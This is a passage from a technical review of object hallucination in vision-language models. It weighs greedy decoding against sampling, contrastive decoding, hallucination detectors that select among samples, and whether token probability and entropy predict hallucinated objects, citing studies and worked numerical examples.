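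This is fairly good evidence that some errors are recoverable, because the model gave a better answer to a direct question with the same weights and the same image. It doesn't prove that the language prior caused the errors. Sun and colleagues note that LLaVA's training included questions in this format, which may have made it better at answering them. Their description of the test also doesn't give the decoding rule for the 500 captions, so sampling may have produced some of the disputed objects. The test also misses every object that the model invents and then confirms when asked.

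### Newer models

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL-8B. Even with greedy decoding, the models had hallucination rates of 12.6% to 15.9% on adversarial POPE questions.

Liu and colleagues ran each question with the clean image, with heavy noise on the visual tokens, and with the same noise but one component's output copied from the clean run. If the copied output moves the model back towards the correct answer, that component carries useful visual information. They sorted the important components into a "grounding pathway", which had a larger effect when the model answered correctly, and a "hallucination pathway", which had a larger effect when it answered incorrectly.

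Between 61% and 83% of the grounding components' effects favoured the right answer on correctly answered questions, compared with only 21% to 33% on hallucinated ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that, in the hallucinated cases, the components that normally carry the visual evidence have come to support the wrong answer, and that the evidence is not missing or weak. But the method may explain much of this reversal, because copying from the clean run pulls the model towards the answer it gave there, which was wrong on these questions.

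Their intervention is more informative. Turning down the hallucination pathway cut hallucination by between 40% and 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two points, while turning down randomly chosen components had no such effect. But some of the improvement may be a general shift towards answering "no". The right answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", so a model that gives fewer false "yes" answers without becoming more accurate must be missing more objects that are really there.

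The same intervention reduced relation errors in three of the five models but had little effect on attribute errors in most of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that attribute errors may come from imprecise vision instead of the language prior. If so, both diagnoses could be right about different errors, although the black banana example shows that priors affect attributes too.

*Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) suggests that invented objects come from the prior. In its tests, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5 captioned COCO images, using greedy decoding by default. The tokens for absent objects matched no patch of the image well. If the models had mistaken something visible for the object, at least one patch would probably have matched.

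The cleanest test of recoverability uses pictures that contradict what a model has learned to expect. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) masked the visual tokens that evoke the familiar answer. Accuracy rose on all five tasks for both models tested, and by more than with a comparable random mask. Masking adds no information, so the models must already have had what they needed to answer correctly. The result also complicates the idea that the prior comes purely from text, since part of the image triggered it here.

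*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tries to show the same thing by sampling. Three models answered questions about images that defy common sense, reasoning step by step at temperature 1. The chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher with eight attempts than with one. The researchers conclude that the models perceive the evidence but the language prior suppresses it. This conclusion is too strong, because guessing produces the same pattern. Choosing between two answers by coin toss gives a 50% chance of being right in one attempt and a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight.

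The problem is not limited to small open models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested both open and closed models on original pictures and altered versions of them. Some models had tools that brought out the relevant detail, yet still sometimes gave the answer their priors favoured. Altered pictures are good for exposing a prior, but they don't show how often it misleads a model on ordinary photographs, where the expected thing is usually there.

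### Contrastive decoding

If the prior is to blame, one remedy is to measure it and subtract it. This is the idea behind visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues introduced. At each step, the method

1. computes the token scores $z_i$ with the original image,
2. computes a second set $z'_i$ with the noised image and the same text,
3. applies the plausibility constraint, which is the min-p cutoff with fraction $\beta$, to the probabilities from the original image, and
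4. converts the remaining scores into new probabilities:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_i - \alpha\,z'_i\big]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\alpha = 0$ restores the original probabilities. Leng and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula amounts to squaring each token's original probability, dividing by its probability under noise, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Any decoding rule can then choose a token using the new probabilities.

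Here is the black banana with made-up numbers:

| Token | Original image | Noised image | Contrast, no constraint | Contrast with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 50% | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| black | 40% | 10% | 53% | 80% |
| green | 9% | 19.99% | 1% | 2% |
| purple | 1% | 0.01% | 33% | 0% |

Greedy decoding on the original image would output "yellow". After the contrast, it outputs "black", the plausible candidate whose probability fell most with the noise. Truncation cannot make this change, because it leaves the order of the surviving tokens unchanged. The "purple" row shows that the method needs the constraint, because dividing by a tiny probability can promote a word that was never plausible. The cutoff is a tenth of 50%, or 5%, which removes "purple". It would also have removed "black", the right answer, if the model had given it only 4%.

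Contrastive decoding helps only if noise lowers the right word's probability more than the wrong word's. If the model never connected the concept to the image, noise may leave the probabilities unchanged, so the contrast changes nothing. Yin and colleagues argue that noise can also hide real objects. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 45% with the original image and 25% with the noised one, the contrast raises "Yes" to 67%, whether or not the object is there. Yin and colleagues conclude from their own tests that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination.

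Two variants produce the second set of scores without a noised image. Instruction contrastive decoding keeps the image and adds a negative prefix to the instruction, which is meant to make the model less reliable. Self-introspective decoding keeps only a few visual tokens that received little attention in the model's early layers, so that these scores come from the least useful parts of the picture.

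A more recent method, ReWEIGH, does not need the degraded input. In *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026) use the model's own output layer to identify which words each part of the image supports. They compare a candidate word's support with what that word typically gets across other images, and penalize the word if its support is unusually low. They report fewer hallucinations in six model families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

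### How far down the right word is

These methods can only promote a word that is still among the candidates. If the right word often ranks just below the wrong one, truncation risks deleting it. This ranking is common in short answers about charts. Chen and colleagues' ChartQA measurements imply that when the model's first answer was wrong, its second was right in slightly more than half of cases, but a decoding rule cannot identify which cases those are.

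In captions, the right word is usually further down the ranking. *Revisit What You See* (2025) examined the steps where a model named an absent object and checked whether any object really in the image was among the other candidates. In one example, the greedy choice was "person", with "mountain", "landscape" and "painting" all in the top five. At least one real object was in the top 50 at 63.2% of the steps examined and in the top 500 at 95.8%. Top-k sampling with k = 50 would therefore have removed every real object at more than a third of the steps. These figures may overstate how often a correct word was available, since a real object may not fit the sentence.

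A token can rank in the top 50 and still have very little probability. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that the five most probable tokens hold about 84.5% of the probability on average, and the top 50 hold more than 96%. The other 45 tokens in the top 50 therefore share roughly 12%, or about a quarter of a percent each. Direct sampling would seldom pick a correct word ranked that low, and it would also pick many wrong ones. Finding the correct word in the top 50 is thus a better argument for reordering the candidates than for sampling from more of them.

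Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, report a much lower rank. They had GPT-4o list things that were visible in 500 COCO images but missing from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, then tracked how LLaVA-1.5 ranked the words for those things. The average rank was around 5,000th in a vocabulary of 32,000. They call this relatively high, and it is well above the middle, but the usual truncation rules would all discard a token at that rank.

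Their figure measures something different, though. It averages over every step of the description, including those where grammar calls for "the" or a comma and no noun could rank high. It also averages over the model's last five layers, although only the final one determines the output. The words are for things the description left out, which may not be the right replacements for anything it got wrong. The more relevant finding is that words for visible things fell in the ranking as a description went on, while hallucinated ones rose. That fits Sun and colleagues' suspicion that the image loses influence as the text grows.

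### Does greedy decoding make hallucination worse?

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of text-only models, lists greedy decoding, beam search and low-temperature sampling among the practices that can increase hallucination. In its example, a model writing a biography picks a probable but wrong occupation, "doctor" instead of "lawyer", and bases the rest of the life story on it.

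The survey cites two papers for the general claim, but neither measures it. Stahlberg and Byrne's 2019 paper on machine translation examines whether a search finds the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. Holtzman and colleagues' paper on text degeneration criticizes beam search for repetition. Repetition is a defect, but a caption can repeat itself without naming anything absent from the image. The biography example isn't specific to greedy decoding either, because a model can just as easily build on a wrong occupation that it sampled at random.

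Lamba and colleagues' account holds for steps where the most likely word is wrong. Suppose that the wrong word has a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Direct sampling is wrong 60% of the time, a temperature of 0.5 raises that to 69%, and greedy decoding is always wrong. When the right word has the 0.6, the error rates are 40%, 31% and zero. As with yes/no questions, greedy decoding makes fewer errors overall if the right word is the more likely one at most steps. However, it repeats the same errors each time, so asking the question again cannot expose them.

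## The view that some randomness is worth keeping

Some researchers and developers prefer to keep some randomness, even if a single random draw is less accurate than greedy decoding. They argue that a picture has many good descriptions, that a system can sample several answers and keep the best, and that models that reason before answering work better with sampling.

### Many good descriptions

Two people describing the same kitchen will mention different things, and both can be right. Sampling several captions offers this kind of variety, but the errors vary too. Suppose each caption mentions a particular real object with probability 0.6 and a particular invented one with probability 0.1, independently of the other captions. Across five captions, the real object appears at least once 99% of the time and the invented one 41% of the time, so someone who reads all five learns more about the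 picture but also reads more falsehoods. Counting only objects that appear in at least two captions helps a lot, because it keeps the real object 91% of the time and the invented one 8% of the time.

The argument also holds that greedy text is repetitive, as GPT-2's beam-search text was. Captions seem to repeat less. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, measured repetition in 500 greedy captions, averaging 91 tokens each, from LLaVA-1.5. About 9% of the two-token sequences repeated an earlier one in the same caption, and the longest repeated stretch averaged three tokens, about the length of "in the background". Long loops appeared when they altered the model's attention to the image, a common way to reduce hallucination. One description of a pan of food then kept repeating "rice pilaf". The model used greedy decoding with and without the alteration, so the alteration caused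 the loops, though greedy decoding may have made them harder to escape.

A test of caption quality also favours greedy decoding. Chen and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL describe 600 images, and GPT-4o compared each description with those of three other captioning models. The score is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. Greedy decoding scored 11.8. With all sampling at temperature 1, the best sampling rule, min-p, scored 5.8, and direct sampling scored −7.2. Greedy decoding therefore seems better for a single description, but the scoring did not reward variety across several descriptions of one image, which is what the argument for randomness is about.

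*HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more surprising case for variety, arguing that invented details can help with a later task. The researchers sampled several captions of each input with the same prompt and used a majority vote among automatic detectors to label each caption faithful or hallucinated. Models then attempted a task using the input and one of the captions. GPT-4o classified 75.6% of skin lesions correctly with hallucinated captions and 63.9% with faithful ones. For plant diseases, the figures were 77.4% and 62.7%. On everyday photographs from GQA, two of the four models did slightly worse with the hallucinated captions.

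This is a weak reason to want hallucination. He and colleagues count unverifiable content as hallucinated, so a caption that correctly guesses a disease can end up in the hallucinated group. Their detectors also mislabelled about one in six of the 180 captions checked by hand. The results also vary erratically with temperature. On skin lesions, hallucinated captions gave an advantage of 9.3 points at temperature 0, a disadvantage of 5.1 at 0.3, and advantages of 11.8 at 0.6 and 3.7 at 0.9. If useful variety explained the gains, they should be smallest at temperature 0, where repeated captions are nearly identical.

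### Choosing among several answers

The second argument accepts that any one sample may be wrong. If each answer is free of hallucination with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ answers is clean is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.4$ and five answers, the chance that at least one is clean is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. But the user receives only one of the five, so the system needs a way to pick out a clean one. Choosing at random brings the chance of a clean answer back to 40%.

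Most real selectors fall in between. Suppose a detector passes 90% of clean answers and 20% of hallucinated ones, and the system returns a random answer from those that pass, or from all of them if none pass.

| Answers sampled | Perfect selector | Imperfect detector | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 72% | 40% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 75% | 40% |

With the imperfect detector, sampling twenty answers instead of five adds only three points. A quarter of the answers that pass are hallucinated however many are sampled, so after the first few answers, improving the detector helps more than sampling more.

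The 92% figure also depends on the answers being independent and every image being equally hard. In practice, all the answers come from the same model and the same image, and some images are much harder than others. If a sampled answer is clean 70% of the time on half the images and 10% of the time on the other half, the average is still 40%. At least one of five samples is then clean 99.8% of the time on the easy images but only 41% of the time on the hard ones, or 70% overall. In the extreme case, where the model's answers are always clean on 40% of images and never clean on the rest, the rate stays at 40% however many samples are drawn.

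Selecting among several samples is least useful where the language prior strongly favours a wrong word, because most samples will contain that word. Raising the temperature makes the samples differ more, but it may also make each one more likely to contain a hallucination.

### Selecting with a hallucination detector

Zohrabi and colleagues tested selection on captions. They call their method beam search, but unlike ordinary beam search it chooses among random samples:

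1. The model samples five continuations of up to 20 tokens each, at temperature 0.5.
2. A detector estimates, for each object mentioned, whether the object is really in the image.
3. The system keeps the continuation with the lowest hallucination score, discards the other four and repeats the process from there.

The score is

$$S = n_h + s_h - 0.1\,(n_c + s_c)$$

where $n_h$ is the number of mentions that the detector classifies as hallucinated and $s_h$ is the sum of its confidence in those verdicts. The terms $n_c$ and $s_c$ are the same quantities for mentions it classifies as correct. At equal confidence, one hallucinated mention cancels out ten correct ones. The small credit for correct mentions discourages the system from simply choosing text that names nothing.

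Selecting every 20 tokens has an advantage over selecting among finished captions. If a caption has five pieces, each clean with probability 0.83, the whole caption is clean about 40% of the time. Five finished captions contain a clean one about 92% of the time. With a perfect detector and independent draws, choosing the best of five candidates for each piece produces a clean caption 99.9% of the time, and the model writes no more text than it would for five finished captions.

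The actual detector is far from perfect. It is a small neural network whose inputs are the model's attention to the image, the model's token probabilities, the position of each object word, and how often the caption repeats that word. For LLaVA-1.5, it classified 90% of object mentions correctly, but labeling every mention correct would have achieved about 85%. Its precision and recall imply that it detected a little under 60% of hallucinated mentions and wrongly flagged about 4% of correct ones.

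Even so, it reduced hallucination considerably. The table gives CHAIR-S, the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the image, on 500 COCO images. The last column shows a different use of the detector, in which GPT-5 edits the flagged objects out of a greedy caption.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary beam search | Selection among samples | Greedy, flagged objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
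| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 | 52.0 | 25.2 | 17.6 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 44.2 | 19.6 | 15.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 | 25.8 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 16.6 |

All five models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary beam search, selection cut CHAIR-S by between 40% and 67%. F1, which here also rewards captions for naming objects that are present, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the method did not work just by naming fewer objects. In one example, the caption from ordinary beam search placed a truck and a bench in a giraffe's zoo enclosure. The selected caption mentioned neither and described a fence instead.

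These results show that sampling can produce captions with fewer invented objects and that an imperfect detector can find those captions, but not that the randomness is necessary. Removing flagged objects from a greedy caption gave a lower CHAIR-S for three of the five models and a slightly higher one for the other two. Most of the benefit seems to come from the detector, which works with either kind of decoding.

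However, selection may work better than removal when the detector is weaker. When Zohrabi and colleagues withheld information about word position and repetition from the LLaVA-1.5 detector, CHAIR-S rose from 25.2% to 29.2% with selection, but from 17.6% to 37.4% with removal from greedy captions. This is likely because selection needs the detector only to rank the five candidates, while removal needs it to judge each object correctly. Selection also keeps the model's own wording and needs no second model to edit it, but the model has to generate roughly five times as much text.

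The test also favoured the detector, because the detector learned from CHAIR's labels on 2,500 COCO images and CHAIR then scored the captions of other COCO images. It may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of images or on objects outside CHAIR's 80 categories.

### Sampling in reasoning models

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and their makers usually recommend sampling for this. According to Chen and colleagues, Alibaba recommends a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 for the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL. These settings exclude the least likely tokens but still let the model choose among several likely ones.

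Google gives similar advice for its Gemini 3 models, which also accept images. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. It explains that earlier models often benefited from adjusting the temperature, but Gemini 3's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting". Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* repeats the advice for cloud customers.

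On 21 July 2026, Google deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, which let developers control how randomly a model samples. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, and future models will return an error if a request includes them. Google advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that sets how a model should behave. These rules can make answers more uniform, but they don't replace greedy decoding, because the model can still draw an improbable token while following them. Outside researchers also can no longer use Google's interface to compare temperatures on these models the way Gazak and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

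Training may explain why a model works best at one setting. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn rewards. To choose the questions, Alibaba's researchers sampled 16 responses to each. They discarded image questions that their largest model got wrong all 16 times, along with any questions that the model in training got right more than 90% of the time. The remaining questions were mostly ones that some samples got right and others got wrong. This kind of learning depends on variation, since 16 identical responses would leave nothing to compare. A model trained on its own sampled reasoning may therefore be less reliable when greedy decoding leads it into text that it rarely saw in training.

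Conditions for selection were also unusually good, because rules or computer code could check each answer to the reasoning tasks. Ordinary photo captions have no equally reliable check. According to the same report, Alibaba's researchers trained the model to avoid excessive repetition by collecting prompts known to cause it and penalizing the model for repeating itself. The risk of looping at low temperature may therefore depend on the model's training as well as the decoding rule.

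### Random reasoning, greedy answer

Chen and colleagues reply that the reasoning and the answer do not need the same decoding rule. Their method, Greedy Decoding for Reasoning Models, lets the model sample its reasoning as usual, then adds that reasoning to the prompt and decodes the final answer greedily. The logic is that different lines of reasoning may be worth exploring, but once the reasoning is complete, sampling the answer can only replace the one the reasoning best supports with a less likely one.

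They tested this on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Thinking with MMMU, ChartQA and BLINK, a set of visual questions that test perception and common sense. Each pair of figures below shows accuracy first when the same rule produced both the reasoning and the answer, then with a greedy answer.

| Rule for the reasoning | MMMU | ChartQA | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 53.22 → 54.44 | 80.94 → 81.09 | 46.08 → 48.29 |
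| Top-k | 54.11 → 54.78 | 80.78 → 81.46 | 44.77 → 47.71 |
| Top-p | 54.56 → 54.67 | 81.56 → 81.82 | 45.13 → 45.98 |
| Min-p | 53.78 → 55.33 | 77.71 → 78.02 | 45.29 → 45.40 |
| ε-sampling | 54.22 → 54.78 | 80.62 → 80.78 | 46.61 → 46.45 |
| η-sampling | 51.89 → 54.22 | 81.25 → 81.41 | 47.13 → 47.66 |
| Beam search | 59.78 → 60.92 | 81.51 → 81.56 | 47.40 → 48.39 |
| Greedy throughout | 54.11 | 81.46 | 45.71 |

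The greedy answer helped in 20 of the 21 comparisons. Across the six sampling rules, the average gain was about 1.1 points on MMMU and BLINK and 0.3 on ChartQA. Small gains make sense if the reasoning nearly determines the answer, because a random draw then rarely changes it. Chen and colleagues also tried three sampling rules on a larger Qwen3-VL-Thinking model, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Greedy answers raised its ChartQA accuracy by 0.55 to 0.72 points.

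The most striking result is 60.92% on MMMU, 6.8 points above fully greedy decoding. Beam search accounts for 5.7 of those points, since it reached 59.78% with no change to the final answer, and choosing the final answer greedily added the other 1.1. Because beam search is deterministic, the result shows the value of exploring several lines of reasoning, which can be done without randomness.

The case for random reasoning is weaker. When the reasoning was sampled and the answer was decoded greedily, all six sampling rules beat fully greedy decoding on MMMU, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, or at most about 11 of the 900 questions. Five of the six did better on BLINK, but on ChartQA only one did better and another tied. Fully greedy decoding also did better than Google's warning about Gemini might suggest. It scored slightly above the average of the ordinary sampling rules on MMMU, slightly below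 it on BLINK, and above five of the six on ChartQA. These results come from one small model made by another company, so Google may still be right about its own models.

All these scores measure only whether the final answer is correct. If the sampled reasoning describes a fork that is not on the table but still arrives at the right option, the response is scored as fully correct. Choosing the answer greedily does not remove the fork from the reasoning, which matters if the user reads that reasoning.

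## Are unlikely words less often supported by the image?

If hallucinations come mainly from unlikely words, words the model gave a low probability should name absent things more often than other words do. If the most likely word is often already wrong, many hallucinated words should have a high probability. Researchers have checked this on finished captions by looking up the probability the model gave each object word when it wrote the word, then using CHAIR's labels to see whether the object is in the image.

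Studies of this question use two measures. The negative log probability, −log p, measures how unlikely the chosen word was. It is 0.1 for a word with a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a word with a probability of 0.1. Entropy, which η-sampling also uses, measures how spread out the whole distribution is. −log p can be high when entropy is low, for example when a random draw picks a word with a probability of 0.01 at a step where another word had 0.95.

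### Older models

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) points out that under direct sampling, the chance of hallucinating at a given step is the total probability of the words the image does not support. Entropy is only an indirect guide to that total. If "mug" and "cup" each have a probability of 0.5 and both fit the image, the chance of hallucinating is zero. If "fork" replaces "cup" and the image shows no fork, the chance rises to 0.5, but the entropy stays the same.

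They tested four captioning networks trained on COCO. In all four, the share of hallucinated objects rose with entropy. The same held for verbs, which they labelled by hand. At most 3% of the verbs were wrong for the picture when the entropy was 0.8 or less, compared with between 22% and 44% when it was above 4.0. The word "motorcycle" had an entropy of 0.58 for a motorcycle standing in a parking lot and 4.80 for one covered in vines.

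Xiao and Wang then split the entropy in two by training several copies of each model. The average entropy of the individual copies is the aleatoric part, and the rest, which comes from their disagreement, is the epistemic part. If three copies each give the same three words a probability of one third, all of the entropy is aleatoric. If each copy is instead 98% sure of a different word, the averaged probabilities are the same, but about 90% of the entropy is epistemic. The correlation with hallucination was between 0.27 and 0.36 for the epistemic part and between 0.13 and 0.30 for the aleatoric part. These correlations are weak, since even 0.36 corresponds to only 13% of the variation.

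This split does not match the earlier distinction between "sofa or couch" and "dog or cat". If every copy of the model divided its probability between "dog" and "cat" in the same way, Xiao and Wang's method would count that uncertainty as aleatoric. An ordinary decoding rule also cannot measure epistemic uncertainty, the more informative kind, because it has only one model's probabilities and cannot compare them with those of other copies.

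Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a similar link in early vision-language models. They scored each object by −log p, which is higher for less probable objects. Hallucinated objects mostly had high scores, while real ones mostly had low scores. Hallucinated objects also tended to appear late in the description. Their correction tool, LURE, therefore marks objects that are improbable or appear late, and a second model reconsiders them.

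*MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) measured how well those two criteria work. On captions from InstructBLIP, an open model with 7 billion parameters, LURE marked 76.5% of the hallucinated objects, but also 42.2% of the real ones. Because real objects are much more common, only 17.5% of the marked objects were hallucinated.

Fieback and colleagues also tested probability (as −log p) and entropy separately, on captions that four 7-billion-parameter models wrote with top-p sampling. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated object is ranked as more likely to be hallucinated than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%. On COCO images, −log p scored between 67% and 74% and entropy between 61% and 66%. On street scenes, where the models hallucinated more, −log p scored only 61% to 64%.

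Fieback and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with beam search, which also produced fewer hallucinations. Entropy did better with beam search, at 71% and 73%. They explain that sampled captions have flatter distributions, so the entropy values of real and hallucinated objects overlap more.

Under sampling, −log p beat entropy by 8.0 points for InstructBLIP and 5.7 for mPLUG-Owl. Under beam search, it was 0.6 points behind for both. Entropy measures only how uncertain the model was at a given step, while −log p also depends on whether the model wrote an unlikely word there. The advantage under sampling therefore suggests that drawing an unlikely word adds risk beyond that from the model's uncertainty, as opponents of sampling would expect. But this pattern comes from two models from 2023, and the study was not designed to test it.

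A classifier with all of MetaToken's features scored 88% to 91% on COCO, far above either measure alone. Fieback and colleagues ranked the eleven kinds of feature using LASSO, a form of regression that adds the most useful features first. The number of times the caption mentions the object ranked first on average, followed by attention to the image, the cumulative log probability of the caption so far, and the log probability of the object itself. Entropy ranked seventh and position last. Position's low rank is misleading, though, because the cumulative log probability falls with every token, so it already contains much of the same information.

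### Newer models

The closest replication on newer models is *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026). They work at Princeton and are not the Chen and colleagues who recommend greedy decoding. Six open models described 5,000 COCO images, and the analysis covers only the first mention of each object. The table gives the AUROC for probability, entropy, and a crude rule that treats objects mentioned later as more likely to be hallucinated.

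| Model | −log p | Entropy | Position in caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 72.4% | 73.4% | 83.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | 72.2% | 73.6% | 83.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 81.1% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| InternVL2 | 64.3% | 65.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 66.5% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.4% | 67.3% | 72.2% |

Objects with lower probability are more often hallucinated in every model, but the link is weaker in the three newer ones. In a random pair of one hallucinated and one real object from Qwen3-VL's captions, the hallucinated object has the lower probability about two times out of three. In all six models, an object's position in the caption predicts hallucination better than its probability does, even though measuring position requires neither the image nor the caption's meaning.

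Faulty labels may account for part of the decline. CHAIR matches words without regard to context, so it would count "people" as hallucinated if a caption called an empty park a great place for people to enjoy. Because newer models hallucinate less, these false alarms may make up a larger share of their recorded errors. Chen and colleagues removed the most obvious case, the colour orange, which CHAIR counts as the fruit.

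A more basic limit is that all six models used greedy decoding, so every token they wrote was the most probable one at its step. A low probability here means that no token was clearly the most likely. The replication therefore shows that errors are more common at uncertain steps, but it did not test words from the tail. The evidence about words ranked below the top one still comes from older models, such as those in MetaToken.

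Confident errors also appear in yes/no answers. *SECOND* (2025) compares LLaVA's right and wrong answers on POPE. The right answers mostly had a high probability, while the probabilities of the wrong ones were spread more evenly over the whole range. A cutoff that caught most of the errors would therefore also reject many confident answers.

### Position and repetition

Since position predicts hallucination so well, any signal that changes over the course of a caption can look like a sign of hallucination. Zohrabi and colleagues showed this for attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input when it writes a token. Earlier researchers had found that models attend more to the image when naming real objects than when naming hallucinated ones. In 5,000 captions from LLaVA-1.5, attention averaged over all positions showed the same pattern. But at most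 individual positions, the model attended to the image at least as much for hallucinated objects as for real ones.

This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. It arises because attention to the image falls as the caption grows, and hallucinated objects come later. Some invented numbers illustrate it:

| | Attention early in caption | Attention late in caption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.50 (80% of objects) | 0.30 (20%) | 0.46 |
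| Hallucinated objects | 0.52 (20% of objects) | 0.32 (80%) | 0.36 |

Hallucinated objects receive slightly more attention at both points, yet their average is much lower.

Repetition causes a similar problem. Captions usually mention a hallucinated object only once but often mention real ones again, and the model attends more to the image at a first mention than at a later one. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

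Position and repetition could also explain why probability is linked to hallucination. Zohrabi and colleagues provide an indirect test. A detector that used only position, repetition and whether a mention was the first had an AUROC of 81.7%. Adding three measures of the model's confidence (the entropy, the highest score and the highest probability) raised this to 82.8%. Adding the attention of each head in every layer raised it to 92.9%. Confidence therefore added little to position and repetition, while detailed attention was very informative, even though averaged attention was misleading. The confidence measures don't include the probability of the chosen word unless it was also the most probable word, so the test may understate how well −log p detects hallucinations in sampled captions.

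Chen and colleagues tested the role of position more directly by editing captions. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all complete sentences before the object, which moved it closer to the start but also removed context. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with bland ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removed most of the context but kept the object's position. The difference between the two versions isolates the effect of position.

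In the larger LLaVA-1.5, position explained 93% and 98% of the change in two attention-based signals. The change in −log p went the other way, with an object's probability falling when it moved earlier in the text. Position alone accounted for roughly 46% of that fall. A long preceding text seems to make any object easier to predict. Late position therefore cannot explain why hallucinated objects have lower probabilities, and it may hide part of the link between low probability and hallucination.

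They also trained a series of classifiers to detect hallucinated objects on the larger LLaVA-1.5, adding signals step by step. They scored each classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged objects that are actually hallucinated as the detector becomes less strict. Random flagging would score 0.23. Position alone scored 0.51, and position with all the internal signals scored 0.66. Adding −log p and entropy raised the score to 0.71. Repetition cannot explain this gain because the test used only first mentions. But probability and entropy added less for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4.

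Probability thus survives the controls that undid averaged attention, but what remains is modest, particularly in newer models.

### With and without the image

Real objects get higher probabilities than hallucinated ones partly because the image shows them. Language alone could also produce this gap, for example if hallucinated objects had rarer names, so Chen and colleagues kept each caption and replaced its image with a plain grey one. Probability and entropy then separated real objects from hallucinated ones no better than chance, and sometimes worse, which means the link between probability and hallucination depends on the image.

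Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to separate two kinds of error. They counted an error as language-based if the hallucinated word was still the model's top choice without the picture. On these errors, every internal signal they tested beat probability and entropy, by 0.12 to 0.24 on the precision-recall measure for the larger LLaVA-1.5. On the remaining errors, probability did about as well as the best internal signal, and for Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 it did better than all of them. Probability is therefore a comparatively poor warning of the errors that the second view emphasizes, where the language prior makes a wrong word likely.

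*Revisit What You See* examines what the image contributes at each step. Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, wrote 500 captions with greedy decoding. The researchers then removed the image, fed the model the same captions and compared its probabilities. They considered only 176 object words and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 within that list, so the figures do not show how likely each word was in the full vocabulary. At each step, they recorded the highest probability of any object in the picture and the highest of any object not in it. The averages were:

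| Steps | Image | Objects in picture | Objects not in picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | with | 24.5% | 20.2% |
| All | without | 21.8% | 22.7% |
| Hallucinated objects only | with | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| Hallucinated objects only | without | 30.3% | 35.2% |

Averaged over all steps, the image raised the probability of real objects and lowered that of absent ones, but the averages make this effect look more decisive than it was. At the median step, the most likely absent object was still more probable than the most likely real one, even with the image present. This is partly because far more of the 176 words name absent objects, so that group has more chances to produce a high value. The averages also include the many steps that call for no object.

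At the 190 steps where the model named an absent object, absent objects necessarily led when the image was present, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. They led by about the same amount when the model was given the caption without the image, and a statistical test found no significant effect of the image on the gap, so at these steps the image neither created the error nor did much to prevent it.

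Real objects can be just as predictable from the text as hallucinated ones. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorts the tokens in detailed descriptions by how much they depend on the image. Most hallucinated objects were among the tokens that depended little on the image, which the researchers attribute to language generation, not poor vision. Most real objects were also in this group.

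### The words the model did not write

All these studies label words that a model produced. Those labels are enough to determine whether low probability is a warning sign, and so to decide which objects a person or a second model should check. But choosing a decoding rule also requires knowing what the model would have written in the same place under a different rule.

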